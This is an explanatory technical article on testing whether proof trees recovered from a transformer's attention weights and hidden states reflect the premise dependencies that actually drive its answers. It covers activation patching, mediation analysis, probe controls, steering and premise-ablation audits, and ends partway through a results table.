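# Testing whether the premise dependencies read from a transformer's internals drive its answers

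## Three trees for one deduction: the logical, the recovered and the causal

Given some facts and if-then rules in a prompt, a language model can often answer correctly whether a further statement holds, without writing out any intermediate steps. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside trained models, have two ways to find out how it does this. They can read the model's internal states with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the problem from those states, and they can often assemble many such predictions into something that looks like a logician's proof. Or they can intervene by changing a premise (a fact or rule in the prompt) or an internal state, then running the model again to see whether the answer changes. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan et al., 2026) describes reading as a way to learn what a model represents and intervening as a way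 to learn what it uses. A reconstructed proof is therefore evidence of what the model represents, and it can be accurate in every detail even if the model reaches its answer some other way.

### How information moves inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token's position in the sequence. A stack of layers then revises each vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final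 position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most likely next token.

A layer has two parts. The attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from one position to another. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, a head produces this at position i:

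output(i) = sum over all j ≤ i of a(i,j) · x(j) · W

Here x(j) is the residual stream at position j, and W is a matrix, fixed by training, that determines what the head copies and in what form. The attention weight a(i,j) is a number between 0 and 1 that scales position j's contribution to position i, and the weights for each position i add up to 1. A large weight does not guarantee a large contribution, because the vector it multiplies may be small. The feedforward block comes after attention. It transforms the vector at each position and adds the result back at that position, without access to the vectors at other positions.

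So attention is the only way for anything in one sentence of the prompt to reach another. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, which can predict the next token only from the present one. Because the sum is limited to j ≤ i, a head can read earlier sentences but not later ones. The model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt, the answer position, so a premise can affect the answer only if some chain of heads carries its influence there.

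### A problem with five premises

Take the following prompt.

- P1: A is true.
- P2: A implies B.
- P3: B implies C.
- P4: D is true.
- P5: D implies E.
- Question: is C true?

The answer is "true". P1 and P2 give B, an intermediate conclusion, and B and P3 give C. The gold tree is this proof drawn as a graph, with one edge for each dependency of a conclusion on a premise or an earlier conclusion. It has four edges: P1 to B, P2 to B, B to C, and P3 to C. P4 and P5 are distractors that support a valid deduction of E, which has no bearing on C. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, generated large numbers of problems like this and graded them by depth of inference, with depth zero for a question that a fact in the prompt settles directly. The question about C has depth two.

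Before the premises are altered, we need a convention for statements that do not follow from the prompt. We count them as false, which logicians call the closed-world assumption. Suppose P1 changes to "A is false". Concluding that B is false, and therefore C, would be a fallacy, because "A implies B" does not determine B when A is false. The rule no longer applies, so neither B nor C can be derived, and both count as false only by convention. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) builds this into the procedure that labels its problems. Under the opposite, open-world convention, the right answer would be "unknown". *A Implies B* (2024), which studies a similar five-variable problem, uses the label "undetermined". The closed-world convention keeps the example simple because only two answers are possible, and because deleting P1 has the same correct answer as negating it.

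### Two models that give the same answers

Imagine a transformer that solves the problem in the order of the proof. Call it the chain model. Once the tokens of each premise have pooled their contents, it proceeds like this:

1. At the last token of P2, a head reads "A is true" from P1. The feedforward block combines this with "A implies B" and writes "B is true" into the residual stream at that position.
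2. In a later layer, a head at the last token of P3 reads "B is true" from the end of P2, and the feedforward block there writes "C is true".
3. In a layer later still, a head at the answer position reads "C is true", and the model outputs "true".

This route depends on the order of the premises. If P3 comes first in the prompt, its tokens can't use any information about B, which only becomes available later in the text. The model would then have to form C later, in the tokens of the question or at the answer position.

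In the gather model, by contrast, heads at the answer position read P1, P2 and P3 directly, possibly all in one layer, and a feedforward block there maps that combination of premises straight to "true". No position ever holds the statement "B is true".

Both models answer the question correctly. They switch to "false" when P1 becomes "A is false" or when P2 or P3 is removed, and their answers don't depend on P4 or P5. A researcher who could see only their answers to such variants could not tell the models apart.

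The chain and gather models do differ internally, and the causal tree shows the difference. It consists of the edges that change the model's answer when an intervention disrupts them. The chain model's causal tree is the same as the gold tree. The gather model's causal tree has three edges, which run directly from P1, P2 and P3 to C, and does not include B.

The recovered tree is the one that a probe reconstructs from attention weights or activations (the model's internal vectors). It could well match the gold tree for both models. In the gather model, the contents of P1 and P2 are both present at the answer position, so a probe trained to detect whether B holds can do the remaining step itself. The recovered tree would then include an intermediate conclusion that the model never computed.

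A recovered tree does not guarantee that a model's conclusion rested on its premises, even when the tree's edges correspond to steps that a person would recognise as valid. Suppose a model had learned a shortcut that bypasses the gold tree, answering "true" unless the word "false" appears somewhere in the premises. It would get both the original problem and the version with "A is false" right, but it would fail when P4 becomes "D is false", a change that should not affect the answer. Its activations could still carry enough detail about the five premises for a probe to assemble all four gold edges. Anyone who relied on that tree to predict the model's answers would not have expected the failure. Clark and colleagues claimed that their transformers could emulate the input and output behaviour of a formal reasoner, but left open whether the models were "reasoning".

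### Putting a number on an intervention

Interventions on a model's internals usually start from a pair of prompts. The clean prompt is the original problem, and the corrupted prompt makes one controlled change that alters the answer, here replacing "A is true" with "A is false". If "true" and "false" are single tokens, the two prompts have the same number of tokens, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other.

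Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that experiments on such a pair detect only the parts of a model that process the difference between the two prompts. A component that encodes only the wording of P3 has the same state in both runs, so swapping that state has no effect, even if the answer depends heavily on P3. Testing the edge from P3 to C requires another corrupted prompt, for instance one that replaces P3 with "F implies C".

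The usual measure of the outcome is the logit difference (LD), the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the competing one. In the example, it is the logit of "true" minus the logit of "false". The order stays the same on the corrupted prompt, so a model that answers both prompts correctly has a positive LD on the clean prompt and a negative LD on the corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer LD to probabilities because components add their outputs to the residual stream, so each tends to shift LD by some fixed amount. The same shift can change a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. The subtraction also cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as a component that only detects that the question calls for a truth value.

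Suppose the logit difference is +4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. A researcher now runs the clean prompt but replaces one internal state with the state from the corrupted run, a technique known as activation patching. The normalised effect of that patch is

(LD clean − LD patched) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

If the patched run still gives +4, the effect is 0. If it gives −4, the effect is 8/8, or 1, and the patch did as much as changing the prompt. If it gives +2, the effect is 2/8, or 0.25, but the model still answers "true", so a count of right and wrong answers would not show the change.

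Some conventions reverse this scale. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patch clean states into the corrupted run and let 1 stand for fully restored performance. For any patched value, their score is one minus the score above. Either score can fall below 0 or above 1. A patched value of −5 in the example would give 1.125.

Intermediate values need careful interpretation. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that damages the model indiscriminately pushes its scores towards uniformity, which alone can move the logit difference. In the example, a model that could no longer choose between "true" and "false" would have a logit difference of 0 and a normalised effect of 0.5. An effect near 0.5 could therefore mean that the patch carried half of the relevant information about A, or that it broke something. Checking the two logits separately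 helps to distinguish these cases.

The answer can flip at an effect other than one half. If the logit difference is +6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, patching brings it to zero only at an effect of 0.75.

The scheme does not work directly for distractors, because changing P4 to "D is false" leaves the correct answer at "true" and the denominator close to zero. Dividing the shift a distractor causes by the eight-point difference between "A is true" and "A is false" puts its influence on the same scale.

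### Total, direct and indirect effect

The chain and gather models differ in how P1 influences the answer. Causal mediation analysis, a statistical method, splits a cause's influence on an outcome into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that does not. In the example, the cause is the truth value that P1 gives to A, the outcome is the logit difference, and the mediator is the internal state at the last token of P2, where the chain model writes "B is true".

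The total effect of P1 is the change in the logit difference when P1 switches from "A is true" to "A is false" and the model recomputes everything. On the normalised scale it equals 1 by construction, for any model that distinguishes the two prompts at all, so it carries no information about the route. To measure the indirect effect through B, keep the prompt clean and set only the mediator to its value from the corrupted run. For the direct effect, do the reverse: corrupt the prompt and hold the mediator at its clean value. The results for the two imaginary models, with the same illustrative numbers as before, are these:

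| Run | P1 in the prompt | State at the end of P2 | Chain model: LD (effect) | Gather model: LD (effect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | A is true | clean | +4 (0) | +4 (0) |
| Total effect | A is false | corrupted | −4 (1) | −4 (1) |
| Indirect effect through B | A is true | corrupted | −4 (1) | +4 (0) |
| Direct effect | A is false | clean | +4 (0) | −4 (1) |

In the chain model, the corrupted state at the end of P2 lacks "B is true", and this causes all the downstream effects. In the gather model, the state at the end of P2 holds only the content of P2, which is the same in both runs, so the patch replaces that state with an identical one.

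Whether an effect is direct depends on the chosen mediator. In the gather model, P1's influence on the answer still passes through attention heads and a feedforward block, and it counts as direct only because it bypasses the end of P2.

*A Implies B* describes the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, and the two do add up to 1 in the table, but they need not in general. Suppose a model contained both routes and answered "true" if either one delivered that result. Corrupting only the B state or only the direct route would leave the other intact, so both effects would be 0 while the total effect stayed at 1. If the model instead answered "true" only when both routes delivered that result, each effect would be 1 and their sum would be 2. An indirect effect of 0 is therefore not enough to conclude that B plays no part in the answer, and a researcher has to disrupt both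 routes at once before concluding that.

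## Reading a proof tree out of attention weights and activations

In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced MechanisticProbe, which recovers a proof tree from a language model's attention weights. They wanted to know whether models solve multi-step problems by reasoning or by recalling memorised answers, and they took a recoverable tree as a sign of reasoning.

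They studied GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. LLaMA answered questions from ProofWriter, a dataset of facts and if-then rules in simple English with annotated proofs, and from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of multiple-choice science questions. On ProofWriter, they tested LLaMA both few-shot, with four solved examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning.

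### From attention weights to a tree

A prompt of 100 tokens produces millions of attention weights in LLaMA, far too many for a simple probe. Hou and colleagues reduced them as follows.

1. They kept only the attention that the end of the prompt pays to earlier text. For GPT-2 this means the last token, and for LLaMA the tokens of the question.
2. They averaged the weights over all the heads in each layer.
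3. For LLaMA, they treated each statement as a single unit. For each question token they averaged the weights on the statement's tokens, then took the largest of these averages over the question tokens.
4. They dropped the layers whose attention LLaMA could do without. In the few-shot ProofWriter setting, this removed the top 13 of 32 layers and cost about two points of accuracy.
5. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an item the commonest label among the most similar labelled examples, predicted whether each statement belongs to the proof.
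6. Another such classifier took the statements that do belong to the proof and predicted the height of each one in the tree.

Suppose the question in the five-premise problem is "is B true?". The procedure reduces each premise to 19 numbers, one for each remaining layer of few-shot LLaMA. A successful probe labels P1 and P2 as useful and the other three as useless, then puts the fact P1 at height 0 and the rule P2 at height 1.

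Hou and colleagues scored each classifier with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results over the labels. Some of that score comes free, because even an untrained transformer's attention depends on where statements stand and how long they are. They therefore ran the same procedure on a randomly initialised copy of the model and rescaled:

S_P1 = (F1(V | A) − F1(V | A_rand)) / (1 − F1(V | A_rand))

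S_P2 = (F1(G | V, A) − F1(G | V, A_rand)) / (1 − F1(G | V, A_rand))

V is the set of useful statements, G is the tree, A is the trained model's reduced attention, and A_rand is the random model's. S_P1 measures how well the probe finds the useful statements, and S_P2 measures how well it assigns their heights once it has the correct set. A score of 0 means the trained model's attention is no more informative than the random model's, and 1 means perfect prediction. With four statements in the prompt, few-shot LLaMA reached an F1 of 79.24% for useful statements against 62.38% for the random model, so S_P1 is 16.86/37.62, or about 44.8%.

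On the number task the probe worked well. Fine-tuned GPT-2 answered more than 91% of problems correctly for every k from 1 to 8, with S_P1 between 77 and 94 and S_P2 between 88 and 98. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 got none right, and S_P1 never exceeded 26. The picture on ProofWriter is more mixed. These are results for problems that need one rule:

| Statements in the prompt | Few-shot accuracy | Few-shot S_P1 | Few-shot S_P2 | Fine-tuned accuracy | Fine-tuned S_P1 | Fine-tuned S_P2 |
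|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.12 | 44.83 | 93.34 | 100 | 48.14 | 96.22 |
| 8 | 92.19 | 27.39 | 83.75 | 100 | 40.09 | 96.44 |
| 16 | 89.55 | 17.18 | 77.85 | 100 | 21.07 | 89.31 |
| 24 | 86.13 | 9.39 | 80.32 | 100 | 17.33 | 94.42 |

As distractors accumulate, few-shot accuracy drops by nine points, while S_P1 loses almost four fifths of its value. The fine-tuned model answers everything correctly at every length, yet its S_P1 still falls by almost two thirds. Unless it has found a shortcut, a model that is always right when given 24 statements must be picking out the relevant ones, and the probe mostly fails to detect this. Averaging over heads may be part of the reason. If one of the 32 heads in a LLaMA layer attends to the needed premise and the rest attend elsewhere, the average keeps only a thirty-second of that head's weight.

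ARC shows the opposite mismatch. On problems of depth one, LLaMA's attention separated useful from useless statements almost perfectly (S_P1 was 97.49), but the model answered only 56% of the problems correctly.

Hou and colleagues also measured how the scores vary with accuracy within ProofWriter. They drew 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 problems and computed few-shot accuracy and both scores on each. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.27 with S_P1 and 0.71 with S_P2. They interpret the higher correlation as a sign that the model is more likely to be right when the probe can detect its reasoning steps. Problem length could produce some of the same correlation, because short problems have both higher accuracy and higher S_P2. They also negated one useless statement per problem, which should not change the answer. Accuracy fell by around 10% where S_P2 was below 0.7 and rose by around 4% where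 it was higher. This intervention changed only a distractor, so it tests robustness to noise and doesn't show which useful premise the answer depended on.

### Heights in place of edges

MechanisticProbe predicts each statement's height in the proof tree, not the edges between statements. The heights alone determine the whole tree because every tree in the evaluation has at most one node at each height above the leaves.

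For ProofWriter, Hou and colleagues also kept only trees of depth one or less, about 70% of the data, because deeper trees are ambiguous. In their example, the premises are "Erin is cold", "If someone is cold then they are rough" and "If someone is rough then they are white". A reasoner can apply the two rules in turn, or merge them into "If someone is cold then they are white" and apply that once. The five-premise problem has the same ambiguity, since P2 and P3 combine into "A implies C" without P1. The question about C has depth two, so their evaluation would have excluded it.

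The restriction also weakens S_P2. In a one-rule problem, the statement at height 0 is a fact and the statement at height 1 is a rule. A classifier that can tell "Erin is cold" from a sentence beginning with "If" would get every height right without any information about which fact feeds which rule. The random-model baseline does not rule this out, because a model can learn to attend differently to facts and rules whether or not it uses that difference in its deductions.

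The probe also discards all attention between premises, which is the attention that does the deduction in the chain model. Only the gather model reads all three useful premises from the answer position, so MechanisticProbe would find them more easily there than in the chain model, which follows the gold tree. Hou and colleagues did check that the full attention matrix gave a similar picture to the reduced one, but they did so by plotting it for GPT-2 on the number task, which has no chain of rules to trace.

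### Removing heads from GPT-2

Hou and colleagues recognised that attention might encode a tree that the model does not use, so they added a causal test on the number task. For each of GPT-2's attention heads, they computed two entropies from its average attention, each of which is low when the attention concentrates on few options. A head with low size entropy attends mainly to numbers of a particular rank, such as the smallest, wherever they appear in the list. A head with low position entropy attends mainly to particular places in the list.

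They then removed heads in order of each entropy, lowest first, and measured accuracy. Removing the 10% of heads with the lowest size entropy caused a large drop. Removing the 40% with the lowest position entropy had little effect, and for k = 1 accuracy stayed high even after they removed 90%. Since the gold tree for this task depends on the sizes of the numbers, not their positions, they concluded that the model reasons by following the tree.

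The experiment supports the narrower claim that GPT-2 needs its size-sensitive heads to find the k-th smallest number, and the comparison with position-sensitive heads shows that the damage does not come from pruning as such. But any procedure for finding the k-th smallest number has to be sensitive to size, even one that does not resemble the tree. Removing a head also removes everything it does, at every position and for every number in the list. The ranking used the entropies and not the probe's predictions, so the test never isolates and disrupts an edge that the probe recovered. The test also covers only one synthetic task, with trees of depth one or less, and Hou and colleagues ran no comparable pruning on LLaMA's deductions.

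### Random models, control tasks and shuffled labels

A high probe score can reflect what the model learned, the architecture and the input text, or the probe itself. A random-model baseline estimates how much comes from the architecture and the input. Hou and colleagues call their random-model baseline a control task, but *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses that term for a different check, devised to measure how much the probe contributes.

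Hewitt and Liang note that a powerful enough probe can learn any task from a representation that preserves all the information in its input. A control task replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones that still follow a rule. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe can learn the tags only by memorising the tag for each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

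They applied this to ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. A linear probe predicted part-of-speech tags with 97.2% accuracy and control tags with 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its similar part-of-speech accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

Hewitt and Liang's test on grammatical trees is closer to recovering proof trees. The probe has to predict which other word each word depends on. The control task gave each vocabulary word a fixed rule, chosen at random, to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with a hidden layer found 92.3% of the real edges and 93.0% of the arbitrary ones. A simpler bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words by a single matrix product, found 89.0% and 82.4%. Random-model baselines can also be high for edges. When they replaced the layers of ELMo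 that carry information between words with untrained ones, a bilinear probe still found 79.9% of the edges.

Control tasks can also give misleading results. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) applied the tagging control to a probe built from a prompted language model, and the probe learned the random tags with 74.48% accuracy. This made it look like the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that the representation can't help a probe learn random labels. Representations encode word identity, and some make it easier to read than others.

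For a proof tree, the most likely shallow cues are the order of statements and the form of sentences, so a useful control has to preserve them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed, and success is more common for early positions. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, so a probe can do well only by working out the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers reported in the main text beat this second control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

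These baselines all compare one reading with another, so a probe that passes every one of them still shows only what the model represents.

### A dependency graph from hidden states

*LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden states instead of attention weights, and graphs that can branch and merge instead of heights. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. In the paper's ProofWriter graphs, the nodes are the facts, the intermediate conclusions and the final answer, and an arrow runs from each premise of a rule application to its conclusion. Rules appear only as arrows, so the five-premise problem would become the three-node graph A → B → C, with arrows in place of P2 and P3. A correct reconstruction therefore could not show separately that B depends on P2.

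Their main models belong to the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and they repeated the probing on four other models, including K2-Think and Phi-4-reasoning. For each node they fed the model the full list of facts and rules followed by the text of that one node, for example "B is true". They averaged the hidden states over the node's tokens to get one vector per node, z, at each layer. Three linear probes then predicted properties of the graph:

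- The depth probe gives each node a single score, w · z. Training pushes the score of a node above the scores of nodes one step shallower. Depth follows the longest path to the answer, so A has depth 0, B depth 1 and C depth 2.
- The distance probe takes the absolute difference between two nodes' vectors and predicts the number of steps between them. Training leaves out pairs with no directed path between them.
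- The adjacency probe takes the same difference and predicts whether an arrow joins the two nodes directly.

To rebuild a graph, they took the node with the highest predicted depth as the answer and pointed every candidate arrow from the shallower node to the deeper one, so the graph could not contain loops. They gave every other node its most probable outgoing arrow, then added more arrows wherever the adjacency and distance predictions passed thresholds tuned on separate data.

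In Qwen3-14B, all three probes did best at around layer 25. Shallow nodes became readable in earlier layers than deep ones, and arrows spanning one step became readable earlier than arrows spanning several. Recall exceeded precision at every layer, so the reconstruction found many true arrows but also added false ones. In one worked example, the reconstruction at layer 22 recovered five of six gold arrows with few errors. Larger Qwen3 models gave clearer graphs. The pattern was broadly similar on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, where another language model had drawn the gold graphs from worked solutions.

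Most of these arrows can be predicted from depth alone. Zhong and colleagues counted how often two nodes in their test graphs share an arrow, grouped by the difference in their depths. At a difference of one, 5,425 of 6,026 pairs (90%) share an arrow. At a difference of two, the share drops to 11%, and it keeps falling as the difference grows. By these counts, a procedure given only each node's depth could join every pair one step apart and reach 90% precision and 82% recall. Hidden states could therefore yield a good reconstruction score while encoding how far along the proof each statement lies and little about which statement supports which.

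Zhong and colleagues compared their probes with three baselines. One hid the facts and rules and showed the model only the node's text, one replaced the hidden states with word-based features, and one shuffled the gold labels. The real probes beat all three by a wide margin on ProofWriter, and shuffling reduced performance nearly to chance. The shuffled baseline is weaker evidence than it seems, because no probe can predict randomly permuted labels for unseen problems. Hewitt and Liang's random labels, by contrast, followed a rule that a probe could memorise. The baselines can also miss shallow cues. A fact stated in the prompt appears word for word earlier in the text, whereas a derived conclusion does not, so a model that detects the repetition has information about depth before it has deduced anything.

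Another difficulty is that the researchers write "B is true" into the prompt and then ask whether the hidden states on those words reflect B's place in the proof. A model could place B correctly once it is stated without forming B when the question concerns C. The gather model might well pass this test. Zhong and colleagues partly addressed this by also reading the model's states on statements it wrote in its own reasoning. As Qwen3-14B generated an answer, the accuracy of the recovered graph rose in runs that ended correctly and stayed flat in the others. The model at least produced these statements itself, but the correlation does not show whether a clear graph helps the answer or whether easy problems lead to both a clear graph and a correct answer.

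### Steering towards the gold graph

To test for influence, Zhong and colleagues altered hidden states in Qwen3-4B while it was solving ProofWriter problems. Once the model had generated 384 tokens, they matched the statements in its text to nodes of the gold graph. They then changed the layer 21 states on those statements by a single step in the direction that most reduces the combined error of the three probes. The step was at most a thousandth of the size of the states. The model continued writing from the altered states.

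The main test used 121 problems that the model had originally got wrong, with three random continuations of each. Without steering, 47 of the 363 continuations reached the right answer. One intervention raised this to 63, and two further interventions, after 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, raised it to 73. Results improved for all three random seeds. On 121 problems that the model had originally solved, the total correct was 332 without steering and between 331 and 336 with it.

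This is better evidence than a probe score, because the researchers changed a state and the answers changed, which suggests that the directions the probes read can influence the outcome. However, the published comparison is only with no steering. Random changes of the same size could also dislodge a model from a wrong line of reasoning, so attributing the gain to graph structure would require comparing against them. The steering steps also depend on the gold graph, so they add information about the correct proof that the model may not have had. A model can benefit from such a hint even if it didn't rely on the same kind of signal in its own successful runs.

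Steering gives even less evidence about a single dependency, because each step moves the states of all the matched statements at once and reduces the errors in depth, distance and adjacency together. The form of the probe also makes it hard to alter one arrow alone. The adjacency score for two nodes u and v is w · |z_u − z_v|, so changing the state of B generally shifts its scores with both A and C. The score is also the same in either order, so the direction of the arrow has to come from the depth probe. A test of the edge from B to C would have to weaken that edge, leave the edge from A to B unchanged, and check that the model now fails on C but still gets B right.

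### Other probes of hierarchy and dependency

Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) included the missing control in their intervention in *H-Probes*. Their prompts contained a small binary tree and asked for the shortest path between some of its nodes. The probes read depth and distance from the hidden states on the path in the model's written answer. The researchers then deleted the probes' six directions from the activations of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and had it answer again. Accuracy fell about as much as when they deleted the six directions of greatest variance in its reasoning text.

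They repeated this on GSM8K with graphs of reasoning steps inferred by a language model. Deleting the distance probe's directions lowered the reasoning model's score by 5.49 points, and deleting an equal number of random directions lowered it by 2.75. For a chat model of the same size, the drops were 33.77 and 6.23 points. The results were mixed on questions about the common ancestor of two nodes in a tree. After the deletion, the model kept 51.52% of its correct answers, compared with 72.73% after a random deletion, but more of its wrong answers also became correct, so its overall accuracy stayed at 40.24%.

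Dawes and colleagues compressed the activations to ten dimensions before probing them. In a side result on the same model, they kept 50 dimensions instead, and the probes read the tree much more accurately, but deleting the directions the probes found disturbed the model's outputs much less. They caution that their deletions may act through correlated structure in the activations, and that how well a feature can be decoded may not match how much it affects the model's behaviour.

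*Physics of Language Models* (2024), which comes nearest to probing single dependencies, trained a GPT-2-sized model from scratch on synthetic word problems in which each sentence defines one quantity in terms of others. After the model had read a problem, the researchers appended the names of two quantities and trained a probe to predict whether one depends on the other, directly or through intermediate steps, with a randomly initialised transformer as the baseline. On problems like those in training, the model's written solutions contained almost no unnecessary calculations. Yet the probe was right in at least 97.8% of cases even for quantities that the answer did not need, including when the question came first and the model therefore had it while reading the problem. The equivalent in the five-premise problem would be a probe that accurately reads E's dependency on D while the model answers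 about C, although that edge has no place in the causal tree for C.

For reasoning that a model writes out, *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compared a dependency graph drawn from the text with one drawn from interventions. The text graph recorded how each step relates to earlier ones in the discourse. The intervention, taken from an earlier method called Thought Anchors, masked all the tokens of one step and measured how much the model's predictions for a later step changed. On competition mathematics problems solved by QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, the two sets of dependencies did not align. *ReasoningFlow* connects this result to earlier findings that distance between steps adds noise to such measurements, so the mismatch may come partly from the causal scores and not only from the text graph.

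## Changing the premises in the prompt and watching the answer

In premise ablation, a researcher deletes, negates or replaces one premise in the prompt, runs the model again and compares the two answers. Unlike steering a model's hidden states or deleting directions from them, this does not require access to the model's internals, so it works even for a commercial model that outsiders can use only by sending it text.

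Clark and colleagues used the deletion version on their transformers, removing each fact or rule in turn and marking it as critical if its removal flipped the model's answer. Measured against the sentences that are logically critical, these predictions had an F1 of 94%, and they were exactly right for over 70% of the questions. *PRover* (2020), which trained a transformer to output a proof along with its answer, repeated the test on problems without negation, where Clark's model had a precision of 98.7% and a recall of 86.9%. The model's answer almost never flipped when an irrelevant sentence was removed, but about one time in eight it stayed the same when a required sentence was removed.

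In the five-premise problem, deleting premises, singly or together, doesn't distinguish the chain model from the gather model. Of the 32 subsets of the premises, both models answer "true" on the four that contain P1, P2 and P3 and "false" on the other 28. Deleting premises therefore identifies the leaves of the causal tree but not how they connect. Finding the connections requires intervening on single paths inside the model.

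### Four ways to take a premise away

Each way of removing a premise also changes something else about the prompt.

| Edit | P1 becomes | P2 becomes | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | (no sentence) | (no sentence) | The prompt gets shorter and later sentences move up |
| Negation | A is false | A does not imply B | A negative word appears |
| Fresh symbol | G is true | G implies B | An unfamiliar symbol appears, connected to nothing |
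| Distractor | E is true | A implies E | Other deductions may appear or disappear |

Deleting a premise fits the closed-world convention, but it shifts every later token, so a model that is sensitive to position may change its answer because of the shift rather than the missing content. Under the open-world convention, deletion also leaves a question with no answer. In the maths examples in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), models without extended reasoning soon noticed that information was missing and declined to answer or asked for more. Reasoning models wrote at great length and then answered anyway, in one case based on an assumption of their own. A changed answer after such a deletion may show only that the model guessed.

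Negating a fact leaves the length and position of everything else unchanged. Negating a rule is harder, because "A does not imply B" withdraws the rule, whereas "A implies not B" is a new rule that, together with P1, proves B false. The negative word can also be a cue in itself. The shortcut model from earlier answers "true" unless the word "false" appears among the premises, so changing P1 to "A is false" flips its answer and makes P1 look like a genuine dependency. Deleting P1 or replacing it with "G is true" leaves the answer at "true", so also trying either of these edits would have exposed the shortcut.

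Replacing a term with a new symbol breaks the link but keeps the form of the sentence. The sentence may still change length, since an invented word often splits into more tokens than a common one, and a model may read an unfamiliar word as a typo for the original. A distractor built from the problem's own vocabulary avoids unfamiliar words but can create a new proof. If P2 becomes "D implies B", then P4 supplies D, B follows again, and C is still true. A researcher who overlooked this would conclude from the unchanged answer that the model ignores P2.

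Rules that contain negation cause a similar problem for every kind of edit, and *PRover* gives this as one reason why removing sentences one at a time is not ideal. Suppose the prompt also contained the rule "if B is not true, then C is true". Deleting P1 breaks the original proof, but B now counts as false, so the extra rule proves C and the correct answer stays "true".

### Ruling out other causes of a changed answer

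Applying the same edit to a distractor estimates how much of the change comes from editing the prompt at all. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) covered the part of a long document that contained the answer and, as a control, random lines of the same area. The random masks changed between 3.7% and 10.1% of correct answers, depending on the model, so an effect of that size would not be evidence that a model had used a particular passage. In the five-premise problem, the control is to delete P4 or P5, preferably one close to the premise under test, so that a similar number of tokens shifts position.

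Paraphrasing controls for wording. Changing P2 from "A implies B" to "if A is true, then B is true" should not change the answer. If both the paraphrase and the ablation change it, the model is reacting to the form of the sentence, and the ablation can't show that the answer depends logically on P2.

Repeated runs control for chance variation in the answers. A model that writes out its reasoning may word it differently each time, and a remotely hosted model can vary even at temperature 0, which is meant to select the most likely token at every step. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models Yuan and colleagues tested, switched between right and wrong on 3% of control questions when given identical inputs. Where the logits are available, the logit difference is a finer measure than the answer alone.

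### Auditing the steps a model writes

When a model writes out its reasoning, ablating a premise can affect each intermediate conclusion as well as the final answer. Nakamura (2026), in *Interventional Grounding Audits*, used these intermediate effects to test dependencies one step at a time. Nakamura ran GPT-4o at temperature 0 on 50 problems from ProntoQA, each with three to five deduction steps and four to seven premises. ProntoQA is a synthetic benchmark in which an invented creature belongs to a category, each category belongs to another, and a gold proof tree records which premises each step needs.

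One of these problems includes the premises "Rex is a bunpus" and "bunpuses are belnuses", from which GPT-4o wrote the step "Rex is a belnus". The audit does the following for every pair of a step and a premise.

1. Replace the premise's target category with an invented word and run the model again. Under consistent substitution, the new word replaces the old one in all the premises, so the proof still works under a new name. Under local substitution, it replaces the old one only in the premise under test, which breaks the proof.
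2. Rephrase the premise without changing its meaning and run the model a third time.
3. Reduce the conclusion of each step to a standard form, such as is(rex, belnus), so that differences in phrasing drop out.
4. Compare the three conclusions. If the substitution changes the conclusion and the rephrasing doesn't, the step counts as dependent on the premise. If neither changes it, the step counts as insensitive.

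Nakamura then matched the model's steps to those in the gold tree and compared the dependencies the audit detected with the tree's direct dependencies. Precision is the share of detected dependencies that the tree contains, and recall is the share of the tree's dependencies that the audit detects. The baseline, self-consistency, samples five answers and measures how often each step recurs.

| Method, on GPT-4o | Precision | Recall | F1 |
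|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0.226 | 0.715 | 0.343 |
| Comparing the raw text of steps | 0.801 | 0.774 | 0.787 |
| Consistent substitution | 0.794 | 0.820 | 0.806 |
| Consistent and local substitution, with a filter | 0.756 | 0.895 | 0.819 |
| Consistent substitution, rules only | 0.794 | 1.000 | 0.885 |

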